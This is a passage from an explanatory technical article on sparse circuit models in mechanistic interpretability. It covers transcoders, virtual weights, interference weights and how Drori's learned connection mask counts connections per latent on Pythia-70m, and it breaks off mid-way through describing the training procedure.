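# Measuring connectivity and sparsity in sparse circuit models, and the cost in reconstruction error

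## Background: dictionaries, latents and circuits

A sparse circuit model describes a neural network's computation as a graph of units, each of which is meant to stand for one concept and depends on only a few earlier units. Such models are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Researchers judge them by how many connections they have per unit and how much of the original network's activity they fail to reproduce. Reducing one tends to increase the other. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Jacob Drori (2025, writing as jacobcd52) trained a sparse circuit model on Pythia-70m, a small six-layer language model, and plotted these two measures against each other. Drori calls the work early-stage, but it is unusually ambitious because it limits the connections through an entire network, while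 earlier work had treated a single layer at a time.

### Transformers and superposition

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then computes on each token's vector separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps at layer $l$ and token $t$ as

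$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, which work in parallel. (In the Pythia models the MLP takes $x_{\text{pre}}$ as its input, so attention and MLP run side by side.) Both steps only ever add to the vector. At any depth, then, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Circuit analysis leans heavily on this: if a unit's input is a sum, one can ask how much of it came from each earlier unit.

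Inside the MLP, a first matrix expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit, and a second matrix projects the result back down. The hidden units are called neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. This makes it harder to use them as the nodes of a circuit graph, even though they seem like the natural choice.

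The usual explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes its near neighbours look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if features are rarely active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

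Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said they did not know how far this carries over to real networks. They hypothesized that a real network is a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser one. Much of the later work amounts to an attempt to describe that larger network.

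### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the feature directions from the activations. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, computes a much longer vector $z$ with $n$ entries, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from it. The entries of $z$ are the latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

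$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when latent $i$ turns on. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

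The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and it pushes most of them to zero.

What one actually wants to keep small is L0, the number of nonzero entries in $z$. The penalty in the loss is a rough substitute, and it has the side effect of shrinking every latent's value, including the values of latents that ought to be on. Gao and colleagues therefore used the TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero:

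$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right)$$

The penalty term disappears, and L0 equals $k$ by construction, or falls slightly below it if the code also applies a ReLU and fewer than $k$ entries are positive. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so $k$ is an average and some tokens get more active latents than others.

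An SAE can have low reconstruction error and low L0 without being a good explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but it would have no interesting structure.

Some researchers now doubt that learned dictionaries are always necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb after a subject ("are" after "The parents"). About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, and circuits built from SAE latents were about as compact. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output, after the projection back down, where circuits needed roughly a hundred times as many units as circuits built from the neurons themselves.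 This result weakens the claim that neurons are useless as nodes, but it comes from four sentence templates and only counts the units that matter for one task. A neuron that matters for verb agreement can still have several unrelated meanings in other contexts. The evidence still favours SAEs on interpretability. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, cite earlier automated tests in which SAE latents were much easier to explain than neurons, even when the tests considered only the most active neurons in a layer.

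### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE has the same vector as its input and its target. A transcoder has nearly the same architecture but a different job. It takes an MLP's input and learns to produce that MLP's output, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|z\|_1$$

So an SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, and a transcoder stands in for the computation between two points.

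The difference matters once one tries to draw connections. Suppose one trains an SAE on each side of an MLP and finds, on some sentence, that an input latent for Polish surnames strongly drives some output latent. The effect runs through all of the MLP's neurons and their nonlinearities, so on another sentence it may be different or absent. Would English surnames also drive the output latent? One sentence cannot settle that. With transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues showed, the direct contribution of an earlier latent $i$ to a later latent $i'$ splits into two factors:

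$$z_i \times \left(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}\right)$$

Here $f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}$ is the decoder vector of the first latent and $f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}$ is the encoder vector of the second. The activation $z_i$ depends on the text. The product in brackets, often called a virtual weight, depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input.

Transcoder latents do not seem to be harder to interpret than SAE latents. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410m without knowing which were which, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's, a difference too small to mean much. Paulo and colleagues found a larger difference with automated scoring, in which one language model writes an explanation of a latent and another uses it to judge whether highlighted tokens activate that latent. On Pythia-160m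 with $k=32$, the transcoder scored 85.4% and the SAE 74.6%.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes one step further. Its latents at a given layer take the residual stream there as input, but they help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

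where $a^{\ell}$ holds the latents at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output, and JumpReLU zeroes every value below a threshold. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each layer that it writes to. Something that the network computes early and uses in many later layers can then be one node in the graph, where ordinary transcoders might need a chain of near-copies. (Ameisen and colleagues call these units features; "latent" is the more neutral word, since whether a given unit captures a real feature of the network is often the thing in dispute.)

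SAEs, transcoders and CLTs are all called dictionaries. Replacing parts of a network with dictionary reconstructions gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for an 18-layer model, and with the largest one, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Their replacement model kept the original network's attention. Drori uses a CLT together with an SAE on each layer's attention output, and also takes the attention patterns from the original.

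### Active latents and alive latents

A latent is active on a token if its value there is nonzero. It is alive if it is active on at least one token of an evaluation set, and dead otherwise. TopK fixes the number of active latents per token in advance, but the number of alive latents has to be measured after training and can be low. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures, and got this down to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents.

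"Alive" and "active" are easy to confuse, and some people say "connections per active latent" when they mean per alive latent. The two averages can differ a lot. If, over a million tokens, one latent is active on every tenth token and another is active only once, an average over alive latents weights them equally, while an average over active latents, taken token by token, gives the first latent 100,000 times as much weight as the second. If common latents have more connections than rare ones, averaging over active latents will make the same model look denser. Drori reports connections per alive latent.

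Whether a latent counts as alive also depends on how many tokens it is checked on. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, whereas Drori evaluates on about one million. A latent that activates once in five million tokens would probably count as alive for Gao and colleagues but dead for Drori.

### Why sparse activations leave dense connections

The graph between latents can be large even when few latents are active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues train CLTs with on the order of a hundred active latents per token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so they prune each graph afterwards.

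Part of the reason is that a dictionary has more latents than the residual stream has dimensions, so its vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The product of one latent's decoder vector with another's encoder vector is therefore almost never exactly zero, and nearly every latent has some small effect on nearly every later one. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these unwanted weights as a central obstacle to describing how a network behaves in general, rather than on one example.

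Drori observes that a latent in an ordinary SAE typically responds slightly to a long tail of upstream latents, and that these effects can add up to a large total even though each may be tiny. For example, suppose that on one token ten upstream latents each add 0.1 to a latent's input, and a thousand others each add 0.002. The ten strong connections supply 1 and the thousand weak ones supply 2. A diagram of only the strong connections would be easy to read but would account for only a third of the input.

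The SAE training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents. It does not depend on how latents at different layers affect one another, so training does not discourage dense connections between them. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary pair of SAEs around an MLP has sparse latents on both sides but a dense computation between them.

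Training dictionaries separately at each layer adds further connections that reflect the dictionaries more than the network, according to *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025). A feature that has one latent at one layer may have none at the next, or it may be split into several narrower latents or absorbed into a correlated one. In a case of absorption, a latent for words beginning with L stays silent on "lion" because a "lion" latent already covers it. Because of such mismatches, a downstream latent that depends on whether the text concerns an animal might have to connect to an "elephant" latent, a "lizard" latent, a "cat" latent and hundreds more.

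Drori argues that latents with fewer connections are easier to understand, using an analogy he credits to Lucy Farnik. A Python function with ten inputs is easier to understand than one with ten thousand, and giving each of the ten thousand a clear name helps only a little. The analogy is an intuition about readability rather than a measurement of it, and Drori expects obvious gains only for latents with fewer than about twenty connections.

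### Activation, circuit and weight sparsity

Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who led the TopK work, distinguishes three meanings of "sparse" in a short note on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most of the network's weights are zero.

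Ordinary SAEs provide only activation sparsity. Farnik and colleagues and Drori add training terms that aim for circuit sparsity too, while leaving the original network's weights unchanged. Weight sparsity is a more drastic way to get circuit sparsity. If the features are the neurons and the individual channels of the residual stream, then a zero weight is a missing connection, and no interference remains to filter out. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. This approach requires training a new network, which is very expensive, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

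With ideal training, limiting the number of connections in a circuit can raise its reconstruction error but never lower it. A graph that permits a hundred connections per latent can ignore ninety of them, so it can always match a graph limited to ten. Each forbidden connection also removes information that a downstream latent could have used. Drori found the expected pattern on Pythia-70m, where the share of variance that the dictionaries failed to explain fell as the number of connections rose. How much the error rises as connections are removed depends on what the many weak connections contain. If they are mostly interference, one can cut nearly all of them with little increase in error. If the original network spreads its computation over thousands of small effects, a graph with ten connections per latent will be easy to read but will misrepresent that computation.

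## Defining a connection and counting connections per latent

Counting connections requires a rule for when one latent depends on another. Most rules use the virtual weight, the fixed number that converts an upstream latent's activation into a contribution to a downstream latent's input. Drori learns which virtual weights to keep and sets the others to zero. Other methods keep all of them and apply a cutoff afterwards, so two methods can give quite different counts for the same latents.

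### Virtual weights

Suppose a downstream dictionary $d$ takes a vector $x$ from the residual stream. Its encoder first computes

$$h^d = W_{\text{enc}}^{d}\,x + b^d$$

and an activation function such as TopK then turns these preactivations into the latents' final values. The vector $x$ is itself a sum of the token's starting vector $x_0$ and the outputs of all earlier layers. If an upstream dictionary $u$ reconstructs each of those outputs from its latent activations $F^u$, with an error $e^u$, then

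$$x = x_0 + \sum_u \left(W_{\text{dec}}^{u}F^u + b^u + e^u\right)$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$h^d = \sum_u V^{ud}F^u + W_{\text{enc}}^{d}\,x_0 + W_{\text{enc}}^{d}\sum_u e^u + c^d, \qquad V^{ud} = W_{\text{enc}}^{d}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{u}$$

where $c^d$ collects the biases. $V^{ud}$ is the virtual weight matrix. It has one row per downstream latent and one column per upstream latent, and its entry $V_{ij}$ is the dot product of downstream latent $i$'s encoder vector with upstream latent $j$'s decoder vector. If $V_{ij}=2$, each unit of activation in latent $j$ adds 2 to the preactivation of latent $i$.

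The derivation requires $x_0$ and the upstream dictionaries' targets to sum exactly to the downstream dictionary's input, so Drori trains a dictionary on every attention output as well as on the MLPs. The error term would be zero if the upstream dictionaries reconstructed their targets perfectly. Drori's sparse model omits this term, so it differs from the original network even when every connection is kept.

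In a small invented example, the residual stream has two dimensions, the downstream latent has the encoder vector $(2, 1)$, and three upstream latents P, Q and R write to the stream. The starting vector and the biases are zero.

| Upstream latent | Decoder vector | Virtual weight | Activation on this token | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Q | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
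| R | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 2 | −0.8 |

Let the upstream reconstruction error be $(0.1, -0.3)$, which contributes $2 \times 0.1 - 0.3 = -0.1$. The preactivation is then $3.0 + 0 - 0.8 - 0.1 = 2.1$. Computing it directly from the residual stream, $(0.4, 1.3)$, gives the same answer, $2 \times 0.4 + 1.3 = 2.1$.

If a mask keeps P and Q but removes R, the sparse model computes 3.0 instead of 2.1. Most of the difference comes from the missing inhibitory connection, and the rest from the missing error term.

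### Corrections for cross-layer decoders and attention

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder has several decoder vectors, and only those for outputs that enter the residual stream before the downstream latent's layer can affect that latent. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up the decoder vectors in between. For upstream latent $j$ at layer $\ell_j$ and downstream latent $i$ at layer $\ell_i$,

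$$V_{ij} = w_{\text{enc}}^{\,i} \cdot \sum_{\ell=\ell_j}^{\ell_i-1} w_{\text{dec}}^{\,j\to\ell}$$

In the small case, suppose P is such a latent and also writes $(-0.5, 0)$ to the next layer's output. For a downstream latent after both layers, P's decoder vectors add up to $(0.5, 0)$, so the virtual weight falls from 2 to 1. An upstream latent can therefore have different virtual weights to two downstream latents that have identical encoders but are at different depths.

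Attention needs a larger change because the attention SAE takes the attention layer's output as its input, and that output is not a plain sum of earlier reconstructions. Each attention head computes how strongly to attend to each earlier token, then copies information from those tokens, transformed by a fixed matrix called the head's OV matrix. The attention probabilities depend nonlinearly on the text, and the layer normalisation before attention, which rescales each token's vector, is also nonlinear.

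Drori deals with this by taking the attention probabilities and the normalisation scales from the original model and treating them as constants. What remains is linear. Each head $h$ gets its own matrix of virtual weights,

$$V^{h} = W_{\text{enc}}^{d}\,W_{\text{OV}}^{h}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{u}$$

and the upstream latents' contribution to attention latent $i$ at token $q$ is

$$\sum_h \sum_{k \le q} A^{h}_{qk}\,s_k \sum_{u,j} V^{h}_{ij}\,F^u_j(k)$$

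Here $A^h_{qk}$ is the attention probability from token $q$ to token $k$ in head $h$, and $s_k$ is the normalisation scale at token $k$. If the virtual weight is 2, the activation is 1.5, the scale is 1 and the head puts half its attention on token $k$, the contribution is 1.5. If the head puts no attention on token $k$, the contribution is zero, even though the virtual weight is the same. The graph therefore describes which information attention moves but not why a head attended where it did.

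Ameisen and colleagues freeze the same quantities but have no dictionaries on the attention outputs. An edge in their graphs sums every linear route from one latent to another, including routes through several attention heads in succession. In Drori's graph, a route through attention must pass through an attention latent, so a single edge in Ameisen's graph can correspond to two or more connections in Drori's. The two kinds of graph would therefore give different counts even without pruning.

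### Four rules for an edge

Nearly every virtual weight is nonzero, so counting each nonzero weight as a connection would include almost every possible connection. Four rules from the literature give four different answers when applied to the small case with invented cutoffs.

| Rule | Connected on this token | Depends on the text | Needs a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mask entry is one (Drori), with P and Q kept | P, Q | No | No |
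| The contribution is larger than 1 in size (simplified from Ameisen and colleagues) | P | Yes | Yes |
| The derivative is larger than 0.3 in size (Farnik and colleagues) | P, R | Yes | Yes |
| The weight is nonzero (Gao and colleagues) | P, Q, R | No | No |

Drori multiplies each virtual weight by a learned mask value of zero or one. When a reader of the post suggested penalising gradients instead, he replied that a mask makes the sparsity exact and avoids an arbitrary threshold when drawing the graph. That is an advantage, but the arbitrary choice has partly moved to the strength of the training penalty on the mask, which determines how many connections survive. Drori tried six strengths to get a range of values.

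The exactness also holds only up to the preactivation. With TopK, whether a latent is active depends partly on other latents' preactivations, so an upstream latent with no connection to latent $i$ can still switch it off by raising another latent's preactivation above that of latent $i$. The connection count does not include this dependence.

**Attribution.** Ameisen and colleagues define the edge between two latents on a prompt as the upstream activation times the virtual weight, including routes through attention. They first remove nodes, keeping about 80% of the influence on the model's output. They then score each edge by multiplying its size, as a share of everything entering its target, by the target's influence on the output. They keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for about 98% of the total score. The number of edges typically falls by a factor of 500.

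They call these thresholds arbitrary, and the choice has a large effect. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, keeping 95% of node influence leaves 236 nodes, while keeping 80% leaves 55. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) first limits the graph to the 4,096 most influential latents, then uses the same 80% for nodes but 95% for edges. Edge counts from the two papers are therefore hard to compare.

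Attribution graphs also describe one prompt at a time. If a latent has five strong inputs on each of a hundred prompts, it could have anywhere from five to five hundred upstream connections in total. A mask fixes the set of connections across all prompts, so a latent with five permitted connections can use only those five on any prompt. Drori calls this a more constraining notion of sparsity but does not claim that it is the right one.

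For an MLP with one SAE on its input and another on its output, Farnik and colleagues measure connections by the derivative of each output latent with respect to each input latent. With $k$ active latents in each SAE, at most $k^2$ of these derivatives can be nonzero on a token, or 1,024 for $k=32$. Derivatives between active latents are almost never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count those that exceed a threshold such as 0.01.

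A derivative describes the effect of a small change, and a latent could respond quite differently to a large one. In a test that lowered input latents by a full unit, where the median activation was 2.5, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of ten million pairs. A small derivative is therefore good evidence of a weak dependence in this setting. However, a fixed cutoff doesn't account for how active the input latent is. A derivative of 0.009 falls below a cutoff of 0.01, but with an input activation of 100 it would contribute 0.9.

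**Nonzero weights.** In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, an edge is any nonzero entry in a weight matrix. One MLP neuron that takes input from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit with three nodes and two edges. This rule works only because training has already set most weights to zero. Nearly all virtual weights between ordinary dictionaries would count as edges under it, as P, Q and R do.

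A nonzero weight can be unimportant. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single MLP weights from two sparse and two dense transformers and measured how much the prediction loss changed. The changes ranged from above $10^{-3}$ to below $10^{-6}$, which was too small to distinguish from noise. They also had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters and tested the rule on new text. The rules passed for only 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense ones.

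Fillingham and colleagues rank every pair of latents by the strength of their interaction, averaged over many samples, and measure how the model's output changes as they keep more or fewer of the top pairs. This method does not require deciding what counts as an edge.

### Interference weights

Keeping only the largest virtual weights is not a reliable way to find important connections, because a large weight often doesn't mark one. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents which never fire together can have large virtual weights between them, which they call interference. These weights have no effect on the network's behaviour, because the downstream latent is off whenever the upstream one is active.

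The cause is again the shortage of dimensions. For two of Drori's dictionaries, $V$ has $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ entries, or about 16.8 million. But $V$ is the product of two matrices joined through the 512-dimensional residual stream. Together those matrices contain only about 4.2 million numbers, so training cannot set each entry of $V$ separately. Strengthening a useful connection also changes many others, and those changes do no harm if the latents they connect are never active together.

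To see how common this is, Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 latents from their 18-layer model and checked whether each connected pair ever fired together in about 150 million tokens. Most of the small weights joined pairs that never did, as did a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. They treat this as suggestive, since some pairs might fire together on rarer text. Large negative weights are harder to judge, because a strongly inhibitory connection can itself stop two latents from firing together.

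One remedy is to rescale each virtual weight by how often and how strongly the two latents are active together. Their preferred version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[F_iF_j]}{\mathbb{E}[F_i]}\,V_{ij}$$

where $i$ is the downstream latent and the averages run over many tokens. If the two latents never fire together, the result is zero. For a latent that promotes the names of games, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link from a latent for ultimate frisbee.

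One drawback of the method is that some extremely small virtual weights get high scores, so the rescaling does more than remove interference. It also handles inhibition badly, because a latent that reliably silences another will rarely be active alongside it. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on the dataset used to compute the averages, which gives up part of the appeal of using weights alone. For example, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents the fixed weights of CLTs as a way to obtain circuits for vision transformers directly, without running attribution over large datasets. Interference is the main reason to be cautious about such circuits.

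Olah and colleagues studied the problem in toy models, where the right answer can be known. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the same network twice from different random starts. The useful weights were similar in both runs, but the interference weights were unrelated. In a second toy model with a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

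The note also distinguishes two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the weights a network has and the weights it would have with enough room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. The two definitions can give different results, since a useful weight may be partly distorted. Applying either one to every pair of latents in a large model takes a lot of computation, and the note mentions a learned mask like Drori's as one practical approach.

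In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a trained one-layer transformer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They chose one layer because its inputs and outputs are tokens, which need no dictionary, so only the MLP required a transcoder. The model has about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and output scores.

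They measured two properties of each weight. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, and a negative value means that the weight was doing harm. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output in either direction. Effectiveness is much cheaper to estimate. For a virtual weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to an output token with predicted probability $p$, it is

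$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p(1-p)\right]$$

A large weight can therefore be ineffective if the token it promotes is never plausible when the source is active.

This happened with the token "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. Its largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output promotes "utions", as if to complete a word like "INutions". That sequence never occurs in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. The weight's effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than that of the strongest weights from the same token. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and the correct next token, "E", second.

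Large weights are sometimes meaningful. The largest weights from a latent for Chinese text, for example, were useful and made obvious sense. Selecting weights by effectiveness also doesn't remove every harmful one. For a latent that responds to the ends of French words, harmful weights remained mixed in with the helpful ones. Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the effectiveness range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

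When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of weights, the loss, which was 3.38 nats on test text, rose by about 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, and removing 99% made the model significantly worse. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Even perfect removal of interference would then leave tens of millions of weights to explain in a one-layer model, which is the most important result for anyone who hopes for a sparse graph. They estimate that about 2.4% of the weights could preserve 90% of the summed helpfulness, but preserving 99% would take 13.6%, and removing many weights together may have effects that these sums don't capture.

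This makes it less likely that the long tail of weak connections is all noise. Turner and colleagues suspect that the remedy is different units rather than a better filter. They trained their transcoders without taking connections into account. Drori instead trains the dictionaries and the mask together, so his latents can in principle change to need fewer inputs. He expects the mask to remove connections between latents that never fire together, while keeping inhibitory connections that matter. He did not test whether the remaining connections were the helpful ones.

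### What C counts

Drori introduces $C$ as the average number of connections per latent, but the results use a narrower definition. For each downstream latent $i$, one counts the mask entries equal to one across all upstream dictionaries:

$$c_i = \sum_u \sum_j M^{ud}_{ij}$$

$C$ is the median of $c_i$ over the latents that are alive when the model runs with its masked connections. The mode matters because more latents were dead in it than when the same dictionaries received the original model's activations.

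An invented example with ten latents shows how much the wording can change the figure for connections per latent. Two of the latents are dead, and the eight live ones have 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 90, 195 and 800 connections.

| Latents included | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The eight alive latents | 150 | 40 |
| All ten, if the dead ones have no connections | 120 | 25 |
| All ten, if the dead ones have 1,000 connections each | 320 | 70 |

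By Drori's definition, $C$ is 40. Taking "average" to mean the mean would give 150, and including the dead latents could give anything from 25 to 320. The case in the last row could occur in practice. A dead latent has no effect on the reconstruction, so only the penalty on the mask can remove its connections. A strong penalty should remove them, but one of Drori's six runs had a penalty of zero.

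The median is a sensible choice for describing a typical latent, since one latent with 800 connections cannot distort it, but it gives little information about the size of the whole graph. In the example, that one latent has two thirds of all the connections, and tracing a circuit through it would be much harder than a reader would expect from $C = 40$. Reporting the mean as well would let readers work out the total number of edges.

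$C$ also counts only incoming connections, whereas Drori's stated intuition is that a feature should both depend on few others and affect few others. Suppose 4,000 downstream latents each have ten inputs, and one of those inputs is always the same upstream latent. Then $C$ is 10, although that upstream latent affects 4,000 others.

The number of possible connections also depends on a latent's layer. Each of Pythia-70m's six layers has an attention SAE and a CLT with 4,096 latents apiece. A latent in the third layer has four upstream dictionaries and so 16,384 possible connections, while one in the last layer has 40,960. For a third-layer latent, 100 connections are 0.6% of the possible ones, but if only one in eight upstream latents is alive, they could be 5% of the connections that can ever be active. Fillingham and colleagues warn that adding inactive latents makes a relative count look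 better, while an absolute count favours small dictionaries with dense connections.

Latents in the first layer have no upstream latents, so their connection count is zero regardless of the mask. If every dictionary had the same number of alive latents, first-layer latents would make up a sixth of the total, and the median count over all latents would equal the 40th percentile of the others. Reports of $C$ should therefore state whether it includes the first layer.

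For attention latents, one also has to decide whether to count each head separately, since an upstream latent could influence an attention latent through any of the eight heads in a Pythia-70m layer. Drori labels one attention latent in the third layer with the number 169, and describes this number both as the number of connections and as the number of upstream latents. This suggests that a pair of latents counts as one connection, however many heads link them.

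The largest omission from the connection count is the dense input from the first residual stream. Every latent receives the term $W_{\text{enc}}^{d}\,x_0$ from the derivation above, directly or through attention, and the mask does not apply to it. Drori would ideally have put an SAE there too but chose to leave it dense. In Pythia, $x_0$ is the embedding of the current token, one fixed vector for each of about 50,000 vocabulary entries. Each latent outside the attention SAEs therefore has an uncounted input with one fixed value per vocabulary token, up to the normalisation scale. A latent with three connections may depend on the current token as well as on three upstream latents.

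Leaving tokens out as nodes makes $C$ smaller than it would be if the graph included them, as the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues and Turner and colleagues do. The graph can still be useful, since the effect of a token's identity is fairly easy to inspect.

### Permitted connections and connections in use

A mask entry of one permits a connection on every token, but the connection contributes only when the upstream latent is active. In the opening example, the mask permits P and Q, but only P contributes. A latent with a hundred permitted connections can therefore have far fewer active inputs on a given token.

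The expected number is easy to calculate. If the upstream latents of latent $i$ fire with probabilities $r_j$, the average number of connections in use is the sum of $r_j$ over the permitted ones. This holds even if the latents tend to fire together. Drori's dictionaries have 4,096 latents each and, it appears, 16 active per token. An upstream latent with the average firing rate is then active on $16/4{,}096$ of tokens, or about 0.4%. For 100 permitted connections, that gives

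$$100 \times \frac{16}{4{,}096} \approx 0.4$$

connections in use. If the firings were independent, about two thirds of tokens would have none at all, and the latent would have to rely on the dense input and its bias.

Dead latents change this considerably. If only 512 latents in each dictionary are alive and all 100 connections lead to them, the 16 active latents per token come from a smaller pool, so each live latent is active on $16/512$ of tokens, or about 3%. About three connections are then in use on average, and only around 4% of tokens have none. In the original dense arrangement, a third-layer latent has four upstream dictionaries with 16 active latents each, so it receives 64 inputs per token.

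These figures apply to latents that take their input from the current token. An attention latent can receive contributions from every earlier token, so on a long text many of its permitted connections may be in use at once. Most of these connections are negligible because the attention probabilities are close to zero.

Real latents will differ from the average, partly because the mask does not select upstream latents at random. Training keeps a connection if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty, which favours upstream latents that fire often or that fire when the downstream latent does. On the tokens where a latent is active, which are the ones a person would inspect to understand it, more of its connections are probably in use than the average suggests. Inhibitory connections, however, may be in use mainly on tokens where the downstream latent is inactive.

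Near-duplicate latents lower the effective number of connections. The attention latent with 169 upstream connections responds to capitalised words after "of", and most of its upstream latents seem to respond to "of" in different contexts. Probably only a few of them are active on any one "of", so the 169 connections act more like a handful of alternatives than 169 separate inputs.

Gao and colleagues report a similar gap for a single task. In one of their weight-sparse models, the circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has four main components, which have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of these edges. The other 32 make no difference to this task, but a full explanation of the four components would have to cover them too.

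## Learning a mask over connections

A latent in the last layer of Pythia-70m has about 41,000 possible upstream connections, and nobody knows in advance which ones are necessary. To learn which to keep, Drori gives every virtual weight an on-off switch, adds a small penalty for each switch that is on, and trains the switches together with the dictionaries by gradient descent. Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann had suggested learning this mask rather than estimating it once at the start of training.

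### Two forward passes

Each layer's attention SAE and CLT run in two modes with the same weights. In the vanilla mode, every encoder receives the original model's activations, so errors in an early dictionary don't affect the input of a later one.

In the sparsely-connected mode, the latents have to supply each other's inputs. The computation goes layer by layer:

1. Run the original model on the text and keep the starting vectors $x_0$, the attention probabilities and the normalisation scales.
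2. Compute the first layer's latents from $x_0$ alone.
3. For each later layer, multiply the earlier latents by the masked virtual weights, add the dense contribution from $x_0$ and the biases, and apply TopK.
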